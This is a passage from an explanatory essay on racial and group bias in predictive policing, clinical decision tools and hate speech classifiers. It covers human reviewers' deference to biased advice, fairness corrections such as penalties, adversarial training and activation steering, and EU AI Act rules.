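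But guessing people's race can also exaggerate a disparity. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared guessed race with the race that North Carolina voters had stated themselves, using local car insurance prices as the outcome. The errors in the guesses varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and were related to prices even after statistical controls. Depending on the analysis, guessed race made disparities look smaller or larger than they were.

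The same could happen in policing. A method that relies on addresses will most easily identify Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If police patrol those neighbourhoods heavily, the people it identifies will have more recorded arrests than Black people elsewhere, and the measured racial gap could be too large.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) uses such guesses more cautiously, by calculating the worst unfairness consistent with them. This can show that a model's calibration is acceptable even when no one's race is known for certain. But the method still compares predictions with the recorded label, so it can't detect a crime that nobody reported or an illness that no doctor looked for.

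## The people who act on the prediction

A biased tool can still be an improvement if the people it replaces were more biased. It may also do little harm if its users notice its mistakes. Testing the model alone can't show whether either condition holds.

Suppose a care score misses 20% of seriously ill patients in Group A and 40% in Group B, and doctors review everyone it does not flag. If they catch half of the missed patients in each group, the shares still missed fall to 10% and 20%. If they catch half in Group A but only a quarter in Group B, the shares fall to 10% and 30%. In the second case the review helps both groups, but the gap is still 20 points. To know whether the score is worth using, the hospital would also need to know how many seriously ill patients in each group its doctors would have missed without it.

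### Analysts and an algorithm in Los Angeles

The best-known comparison of this kind is the Los Angeles trial of PredPol's algorithm. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, counted arrests in the three participating police divisions. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or a police analyst's, chosen at random, and did not know which they had. The analysis covers 261 analyst days and 249 algorithm days. The table adds up the three divisions' published counts, with one division's algorithm days scaled up to match its analyst days.

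| People arrested | Whole divisions, analyst days | Whole divisions, algorithm days | Inside the boxes, analyst days | Inside the boxes, algorithm days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

The racial mix of arrests did not differ to a statistically significant degree on algorithm days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but so did reported crime there, because the algorithm chose busier places. Arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

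The whole-division figures offer limited reassurance, because only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes. Even a large change there would hardly show in the totals. The box figures are more relevant, but they are based on few arrests. In the Southwest division, where most of the box arrests took place, the Black share of those arrests rose from 70% to 76%. Chance could easily explain that increase, but the counts are also compatible with a rise of 17 percentage points.

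Brantingham and colleagues accept that this comparison would not reveal a bias present on both kinds of day, such as officers searching Black residents more readily wherever they patrol. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

The trial also could not reveal a slow feedback loop, because it lasted less than eight months in each division. Officers switched between the two maps from day to day, so any distortion the algorithm added to the crime records would have affected the analysts' maps too. A test of long-run effects would have to keep some districts on one method for years.

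Brantingham and Mohler were both directors of PredPol, so an independent repeat would be useful, though anyone can check the arithmetic from the published counts. The results support only the conclusion that, for burglary and car crime over a few months, the algorithm did not make arrests detectably more unequal than the analysts did. Similarly, in the Baltimore simulation, ordinary hot spot maps had much the same problems as PredPol's.

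### Judges and clinicians without the tool

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending when judges used risk scores rather than working alone. These averages don't show whether every racial group benefited.

Judges can also undo a score's effect, for better or worse. In one trial described in *Man and machine*, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time. In another study, race, age, employment and marital status all predicted departures from the advice, and these departures gave Black people longer sentences. A fairer score would not have prevented that. But some judges outperformed the algorithm, so a court that banned departures would lose good decisions along with bad ones. In Kentucky, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic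 AI* (2026), judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice, so a study in the first year could have overstated the tool's influence.

*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, a small 2023 study, tested two chatbots on 19 written cases that researchers had already used to test clinicians for bias. In one heart case, the clinicians suggested coronary artery disease for Black men and white men. One chatbot also suggested it for white women, but not for Black women or for Hispanic patients of either sex. The other suggested it for everyone except Hispanic men. Both chatbots are long out of date, but the result shows that a person and a machine can fail different patients, which makes an average bias score a poor basis for choosing between them.

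### Wrong advice and the doctors who follow it

Most hospitals use software to advise clinicians rather than replace them, so it matters whether clinicians can tell when the advice is biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

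One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of advice changed that figure.

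| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased advice did far more harm than the ordinary advice did good. Heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval allows for a benefit of up to 7.2 points, so heatmaps may help somewhat, but even 7.2 points would not make up for the biased advice. Heatmaps don't seem to add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7% and adding heatmap-style explanations raised it only to 88.5%.

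Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

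A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, but it might keep a biased product whose errors fell on a small group. If 5% of patients belong to a group for which 30% of suggestions are wrong, those errors add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Clinicians would see mostly good advice and learn to trust it.

### Police or an ambulance

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how biased advice affects a decision that involves both medicine and policing. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might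 turn violent. They randomized whether each summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants had no advice. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. Some saw advice from an unbiased version, and others from a version that the researchers had trained, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

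The table gives the odds of calling the police for a Black man compared with a white man, and for a Muslim man compared with one whose religion wasn't in the summary. A value of 1 means no difference. At 1.5, a person who called the police for 40% of white men would call them for 50% of Black men.

| | Clinicians, Black | Clinicians, Muslim | Others, Black | Others, Muslim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
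| No advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the figures for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. People who had treated the groups alike without advice stopped doing so when they received a biased model's recommendations. Clinical training made little difference. The disparity disappeared when the same model only flagged a risk.

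Flags may simply have had less influence of any kind, which fits the data at least as well as the idea that they help people think for themselves. A recommendation from the biased model roughly tripled clinicians' odds of calling the police and almost quadrupled other people's, while a flag from the same model had no measurable effect on either group. People outside medicine also took little notice of flags from the *unbiased* model, so for them the softer wording worked by making the advice useless. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags, so the wording may have left them room to judge, although Adam and colleagues suggest that they may simply have thought the biased model suggested calling the police too often.

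The participants' fair decisions without advice may also understate their bias. The summaries stated race outright, which may have put some people on their guard. Adam and colleagues note that a name, a voice or a photograph might have produced more bias.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Fifty US doctors watched an actor describe chest pain, answered four questions, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, a similar gain. But on the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared advice for either patient. The trial shows that good, even-handed advice can help patients equally. It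 used only one case and didn't test whether doctors would catch biased advice.

### Reviewers who know the tool may discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission tested whether people resist biased advice when warned about it. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sums test or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they picked well.

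Some participants worked alone. Others got advice from one of two models: a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" model, which used neither. The two advised groups followed their model equally often, even though the researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair model's advice to get the applicant they wanted. Human reviewers therefore let the model's bias through and also added their own. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. Paying participants for picking high performers may have encouraged the same attitude in the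 experiment, but real employers also reward people for this.

The starkest figures on people following biased advice also come from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that favoured certain races. According to HR Dive, people who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a moderately biased system, their choices matched its preferences, whichever group it favoured. With a severely biased one, they were only slightly less biased than the system. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that up to 90% of them chose the candidates the system favoured.

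People don't always defer this much. *Man and machine* cites an experiment on predicting reoffending in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The reason for the difference is unclear because the tasks differ so much. Someone choosing between two similar résumés may have no strong opinion to give up, and a tool would have the most influence in such close cases.

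### Moderators who make the same mistake

Platforms often send doubtful posts to a moderator, which works only if the moderator's mistakes differ from the classifier's. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts about racism, and a moderator shown all the harmless posts, flagged or not, would also wrongly remove 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of the harmless posts are removed after both steps. If they misjudge the same posts, 30% are removed, the same as without review.

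In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) found signs that algorithms and users make the same mistakes in flagging posts on a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism, and so did the network's users. These users were not trained moderators, who might do better. But if a platform treats users' reports as independent confirmation of its classifier's flags, it will be too confident in removing these posts.

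In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed came to view the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. A false positive can therefore also harm people who didn't write the post.

The researchers also found that reframing the platform's guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence these accounts. This remedy takes little effort, but it changes the reviewers' decisions, not the software. A classifier trained on old labels would keep flagging the same posts until someone retrained it.

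### A human in the loop

Vendors and lawmakers often propose human review as the remedy for a biased model. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such policies are unlikely to protect people, even when reviewers have real discretion. People defer to automated systems, lose skills they no longer practise, and feel less responsible for the outcome. Later experiments mostly support this argument. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) also cites research in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

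Checking accuracy alone may not reveal the problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received AI recommendations began to say yes on weaker evidence, although their overall performance did not change. People who saw no recommendation kept a stricter standard. In a hospital or a moderation team, a shift like this would produce more false alarms and fewer missed cases, and the two kinds of error could harm different groups.

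Police can be expected to review a program's output but do little to check it. In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, because facial recognition software had picked out her face. She spent more than five months in jail. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) notes that the software's maker said police must corroborate a match independently, and that it is unclear how much they did so. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US deportation officer who chose where to raid with the help of a program that scores addresses. The officer testified that they did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

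*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for real oversight. The system has to respond to the reviewer's reasons, and someone has to understand the system and be able to change what it does. The deportation officer did not meet the second condition. The professionals in the European experiment came closer, because they knew which inputs the model used and could reject its advice. But they still let its bias affect their decisions, so the conditions look necessary but not sufficient.

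An organisation that relies on human review should therefore measure how well the reviewers perform, as it would for the model. It could slip cases with deliberately wrong advice into their normal work, spread across groups, and count how many they catch. The results would probably depend on whether reviewers have anything to check the advice against. A doctor can order a blood test, a moderator can ask someone who knows the dialect, and detectives could have checked Lipps's alibi. A patrol officer with a map of predicted burglaries has the least to check it against, because nobody can tell at roll call whether the forecast is right.

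## Training models to treat groups more equally

Since human reviewers leave much of a model's bias uncorrected, many researchers try to remove it from the model itself. They can change the data, the training or the threshold for acting on a score. These corrections often narrow the gap they target, but they usually make something else worse, and some fail when the model is used in a new place.

### Three places to make a correction

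Alikhademi and colleagues sort corrections by when developers make them. Before training, developers can change the data, as Ensign and colleagues do when they filter patrol records. Some methods alter the data so that outcomes depend less on race, but Alikhademi and colleagues point out that few tools use race explicitly, which limits these methods.

During training, developers can add a penalty for unequal treatment. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, give the general form. Training looks for the model that minimises

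L + λR

- L is the model's average error in predicting the label.
- R measures the gap between groups, for instance in their average scores or error rates.
- λ is the weight of the penalty. At 0, the model trains as usual.

Suppose two equally large groups have recorded rates of 30% and 10%, and a simple model gives everyone in a group the same score. If L is the average squared error and R is the squared difference between the two groups' scores, then L + λR is smallest when the scores differ by 20/(1 + 4λ) percentage points.

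| λ | Score for Group A | Score for Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 22% | 18% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 19.8% |

If the records are right, the penalty makes both groups' scores wrong. If both groups have a true rate of 30%, but the records miss two thirds of Group B's cases, a high λ makes the scores equal, as they should be, but puts both at about 20%, which is too low.

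After training, developers can leave the scores alone and set a different threshold for each group. Suppose 200 patients in Group B will have an emergency, and a threshold of 50% catches 120 of them. Another 100 patients in the group score 40%, and 40 of those will have an emergency. Lowering Group B's threshold to 40% reduces the share of its emergencies missed from 40% to 20%. But a patient in Group B who scores 40% then gets a nurse, while a patient in Group A with the same score does not. The hospital also has to know each patient's group, and it has to add 100 places or take them from other patients.

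### Even patrols in Indianapolis

Two of PredPol's founders helped to test a penalty on crime maps. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018) trained an aftershock model on Indianapolis crime records from 2012. For each day of 2013, the model picked the 50 squares, each 300 metres wide, with the highest predicted crime. The penalty was

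R = Σ(pₘ − pₘ′)²

where pₘ is the share of group m that lives in the chosen squares on an average day. The sum covers every pair among white, Black and Hispanic residents. To shift patrols in this way, the model used the racial make-up of each area as an input, which PredPol's product did not.

Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents 2 to 4 times as much, depending on the type of crime. With it, patrol levels were nearly even for robbery and car theft. For burglary and aggravated assault, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more than white residents.

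The penalised maps captured 23% to 71% fewer crimes than the ordinary maps, but they still did at least six times as well as picking squares at random.

Whether this loss matters depends on whether the records are biased. Mohler and colleagues note that if biased arrests inflated the figures for minority neighbourhoods, some of the ordinary map's accuracy came from predicting that bias. But if residents of those neighbourhoods do suffer more crime, the penalty takes police away from victims. The researchers did not test which was true in Indianapolis. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so biased arrests are unlikely to explain the whole gap for those crimes.

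Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, found a similarly large loss with a different method, which limits how unequally a police force may allocate patrols. In a hypothetical example, perfect equality reduced the plan's yield from 30 crimes to 17. Wheeler considers it more realistic for a police force to promise that a forecast won't make existing racial disparities worse. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) also aims for less than strict equality. It removes inputs correlated with race from a patrol tool called ResourceRouter while trying to preserve the tool's accuracy.

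### Penalties on hospital predictions

Pfohl and colleagues tested penalties on a much larger scale. They used records of 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston and about eight million people in an insurance database. Their models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They tried six penalties, each at ten weights from 0.001 to 10, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient trait (race and ethnicity, sex or age).

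The penalties usually reduced the gap they targeted. But when a readmission model was trained to treat readmitted women and men more alike, the largest penalty weight left a bigger gap than no penalty. With few exceptions, raising the weight of a penalty on unequal error rates also made predictions steadily worse within every group, including the groups it was meant to help. Calibration generally got worse too.

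Penalties on unequal average scores had more varied effects. Some did little harm, and one improved a model's predictions for Black patients. Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model gave a Black patient who was readmitted a higher risk score than one who was not 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the penalty, this rose to 69%. This small gain is uncertain because the test set probably included only about 45 readmissions of Black patients.

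Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may exaggerate the trade-off. Other methods that set a maximum gap and search for the most accurate model within it might lose less accuracy.

### Hiding dialect from a classifier

A model can't treat groups differently if it can't tell them apart. *Adversarial training* tries to achieve this even when the inputs reveal the group. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used it to hide African American English (AAE) from a hate speech classifier:

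1. One part of the model, the encoder, turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns to predict the tweet's label from those numbers.
2. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to tell from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE.
3. Further training changes the encoder so that its numbers still predict the label but leave the adversary guessing.

Steps 2 and 3 then alternate. Xia and colleagues used the same two Twitter datasets as Sap and colleagues. On the larger dataset, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The encoder's output still contained much information about dialect, and training long enough to remove more of it sharply reduced accuracy.

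On the smaller dataset, the error rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets as hateful or offensive, which left only 49 harmless ones in the test, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the correction did not help on a separate collection of 20,000 AAE tweets either. With labels like these, the model has almost no examples of harmless AAE tweets to learn from.

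### Changing the training or changing the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic corrections with a direct change to the labels. In "debiased training", a small model given only a tweet's probable dialect trains alongside the main one. The small model accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, which should leave the main model to learn the rest, and the researchers discard the small model after training. Another method keeps only a third of the training tweets, here those hardest for a model to classify, because a model may learn shortcuts from easy examples.

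Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate each AAE tweet labelled "toxic" into the English typical of white users. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The last two columns of the table cover tweets by survey participants who had stated their race.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged |
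| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Debiased training made hardly any difference. Training on only the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on African American English (AAE) but left the gap in how often Black and white authors were flagged almost unchanged. Changing 12% of the toxic labels on AAE tweets worked best on both measures, although the classifier still flagged Black authors 1.5 times as often as white authors.

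Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because researchers developed the automatic methods for tasks with one correct answer, where the model finds a shortcut to it. Here the hate speech labels themselves reflect prejudice against a dialect, so a model that avoids every shortcut still learns the prejudice.

Automatic methods reduced false alarms triggered by swear words more than those triggered by dialect, because swear words are easier to list than the features of a dialect. One version cut the false alarm rate on harmless tweets with swear words from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

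Zhou and colleagues present the relabelling only as a demonstration and advise against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and the classifier that judged its translations was trained on similarly biased labels. They recommend recruiting annotators who speak AAE. Telling annotators about a tweet's dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, would be a cheaper way to change the labels.

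### Fair in one hospital, unfair in the next

Models that read chest X-rays can predict a patient's race, sex and age from the image far better than radiologists can. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, using standard training and five alternatives, including adversarial training. They found that models tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups when these traits could be predicted more accurately from their internal representations.

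In Boston, an ordinary model for spotting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in false negative rates between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Several corrected models closed the gap with almost no loss in overall performance. This is a better result than Pfohl and colleagues had with penalties, but the corrections also involved a tradeoff. Among models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, those with more equal error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

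The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, they tended to be less fair. In another three, the relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

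*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study, shows how this can happen. A model trained on X-rays from California wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, differences between the hospitals made this error 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

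Developers usually can't test a model in every hospital that might buy it. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and trait, picking a model whose internal numbers contained little information about patients' traits worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap between groups on the data it was developed on. Adversarial training transferred best of the methods tested. A hospital would still need to check the model on its own patients. Accuracy can also fall at a new hospital. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears.

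### Steering a language model

General-purpose language models are expensive to retrain, so some researchers alter their internal activity while they run. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies this method, called activation steering, to six open models. The researchers paired thousands of AAE tweets with versions in standard English and recorded the numbers inside each model as it processed them. The average difference between the two sets gives a "dialect direction". They then identified the four layers of the model that most affected its preference between dialects. During use, they added a small amount of the dialect direction at those layers:

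h′ = h + βwv

Here h is the layer's normal activity, v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's share of the correction, and β is the correction's overall strength. The model's own parameters do not change.

In the test, each model was given the start of an AAE tweet and chose which of two endings fitted better, one in AAE and one in standard English. Before steering, the models chose the AAE ending 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised this by 18 to 24 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 6 to 12. When the tweet began in standard English, the models' choices changed by less than three points. Steering also made a model more likely to give the same sentiment judgment for a tweet and its translation, but even the best models gave different answers for about 14% of pairs.

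These tests measure how a model continues a text and judges its mood. The study did not test whether steering would stop a model from flagging harmless AAE posts or from making the association Hofmann and colleagues found between AAE speakers and crime. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activity, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

### Levelling down

Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients in Group A and 20% in Group B. Developers could close the gap by cutting the rate to 10% in Group B or by raising it to 20% in Group A. Either change reduces the penalty R to zero. If Group B's records are sparse, improving its predictions may be impossible, and a model trained with a high λ will only get worse for Group A.

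This is called *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers have ended up doing it because they adopted, without defending it, the strict egalitarian view that justice depends only on how equal people are. Philosophers have long objected that a strict egalitarian would have to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people are better off and nobody is worse off. One reply is that such equality could be better in one respect but worse overall, though this hardly helps the additional patients in Group A whose illness the model now misses.

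The levelling-down objection applies when the better-served group loses and nobody gains, as in many of the hospital models that Pfohl and colleagues penalised. It doesn't apply if a hospital with 100 nurses' places moves 20 of them to sicker patients in Group B, because Group A loses but Group B gains. The gap between groups could fall from ten points to zero in either case, so developers should publish each group's error rates before and after a correction.

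Training can also minimise the error of whichever group the model currently serves worst, instead of penalising the gap between groups. Making predictions worse for a better-served group then brings no benefit. One method that Yang and colleagues tested works roughly this way, and it was among those that closed the age gap in predictions of enlarged hearts in Boston.

### When to change the label instead

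A fairness penalty can be useless or harmful when a model is trained on the wrong label, as with the care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The score already predicted costs accurately for both groups, so a penalty for unequal calibration would have changed almost nothing. A penalty for unequal selection rates would have given Black patients fewer places, although they needed more, because they were about 12% of the patients in the study but 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic selection. Changing the label removed most of the bias without a fairness penalty.

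Each correction depends on different conditions:

| Correction | Can work if | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add examples | Labels are sound, but a group or a kind of harmless case is rare | Does not correct biased labels |
| Change the label | Someone can measure the target better, at least for past cases | A better measure may not exist |
| Penalise gaps | Labels are sound enough to show which errors to equalise | Often lowers accuracy, sometimes for everyone |
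| Hide the group | The group has no real bearing on the outcome | May remove useful information with it |
| Separate thresholds | Scores rank people well within each group | People with the same score get different treatment |
| Steer the model | Developers can reach its internal activity | Little evidence on real decisions |

Developers should check the label before trying to equalise errors, because error rates measured against a bad label can lead them to adjust the model in the wrong direction. Where no better label exists, as with most crime maps, a penalty during training could still limit how unequally patrols are distributed across groups. But choosing the weight of that penalty would be a political decision about how to share protection and intrusion, which crime records cannot settle.

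## Laws, bans and withdrawals

Technical corrections to a model don't settle whether police, hospitals and platforms should use it, or who should check it. The EU bans some predictions about who will commit a crime, US health regulators hold hospitals responsible for the tools they use, and the EU requires platforms to explain their decisions and hear appeals. Several US police departments stopped using crime prediction software before any law required it.

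### Police forces that stopped

Chicago police stopped using the Strategic Subject List in November 2019. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found that people on an early version of the list were about as likely to be shot as similar people not on it, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020. Campaigners had long attacked the program as racist, but the police chief cited its cost during the pandemic. Two months later, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, became the first US city to ban predictive policing.

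None of these decisions was based on comparing the software with the policing that would replace it. Outsiders also had difficulty judging the software's performance, because few departments kept or released the necessary records. The exception is Plainfield, New Jersey, where The Markup compared 23,631 predictions made for the police between February and December 2018 with the crimes that people later reported. Each prediction gave one type of crime, one location and one shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 were right, a success rate of under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

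A patrol might prevent the crime that the software predicted, which would make a good prediction look wrong. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excluded every location that officers had visited. There were only 129 such locations, and including them made no significant difference. Plainfield officials said that even those visits were coincidences, because they had never used the software to direct patrols.

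The low success rate partly reflects the number of predictions. Plainfield received about 80 a day, but residents never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. If four crimes of the predicted types happened in a day, and each could match only one prediction, even perfect software would be right only 5% of the time. Some crimes also went unreported. A fairer test would compare the software with an analyst who is given the same number of boxes. The Los Angeles trial did this, and the algorithm did better. But officers in Plainfield would still have had to visit more than 230 locations for each crime the software correctly predicted, and any needless stops along the way would have harmed residents.

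Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol and later cancelled. When the company behind PredPol closed at the end of 2023, its customers moved to a SoundThinking platform that also helps decide where officers patrol. SoundThinking hired the company's engineers but said it had not bought the crime prediction code.

### Programmes that continue

Some newer programmes examine individuals instead of places. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol uses licence plate cameras, some of them far from any border, to flag drivers whose routes look suspicious. Local police may then stop the car for a minor offence such as failing to signal, so the driver may never learn the real reason for the stop. A driver's routes, like their address, can reveal much about their ethnicity.

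The British government announced in August 2025 that it would spend an initial £4 million on an AI crime map of England and Wales, to be ready by 2030. Amnesty International UK had counted 32 police forces that had used predictions about places and 11 that had used predictions about individuals. The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether official data can predict who will kill, and describes the work as research only. The EU's AI Act does not bind British police. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the human rights group Liberty, calls for mandatory independent testing, a regulator, and a right for people to know about and challenge decisions that AI has influenced.

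Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes a plan to give the EU's police agency far more personal data, as part of a wider expansion of police AI. Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) reports that US police departments increasingly use AI to draft reports and analyse evidence. Although neither task is a forecast, future crime predictions will draw on police reports, so errors in the drafts could end up in the training data.

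### What the EU bans

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "solely" from profiling or an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another is a tool that rates children as likely offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score.

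The word "solely" in the ban leaves a lot of crime prediction legal. Police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, such as evidence that two suspects discussed buying guns in an online chat group. Other information can also take a system outside the ban, but the Commission says it must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a token input is not enough. A list like Chicago's would be a hard case because it used records of arrests and shootings, which are more than personal characteristics, but those records did not link anyone to a particular new crime.

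Place-based prediction mostly falls outside the ban because a crime map does not assess an individual. That changes if police use a neighbourhood's risk score in a prediction about someone who lives there. Systems outside the ban can still count as "high-risk", meaning legal but subject to requirements on data quality, bias and human oversight. But the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that the high-risk categories for policing do not cover mapping places either.

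| Tool | Treatment under the AI Act | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction of a person's offending from a profile alone | Banned | February 2025 |
| Prediction of a person's offending that also uses other substantial facts | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Crime map without personal profiles | Neither banned nor high-risk | None |
| Software that ranks emergency calls or emergency patients | High-risk | December 2027 |
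| Hate speech classifier | Neither banned nor high-risk | None |

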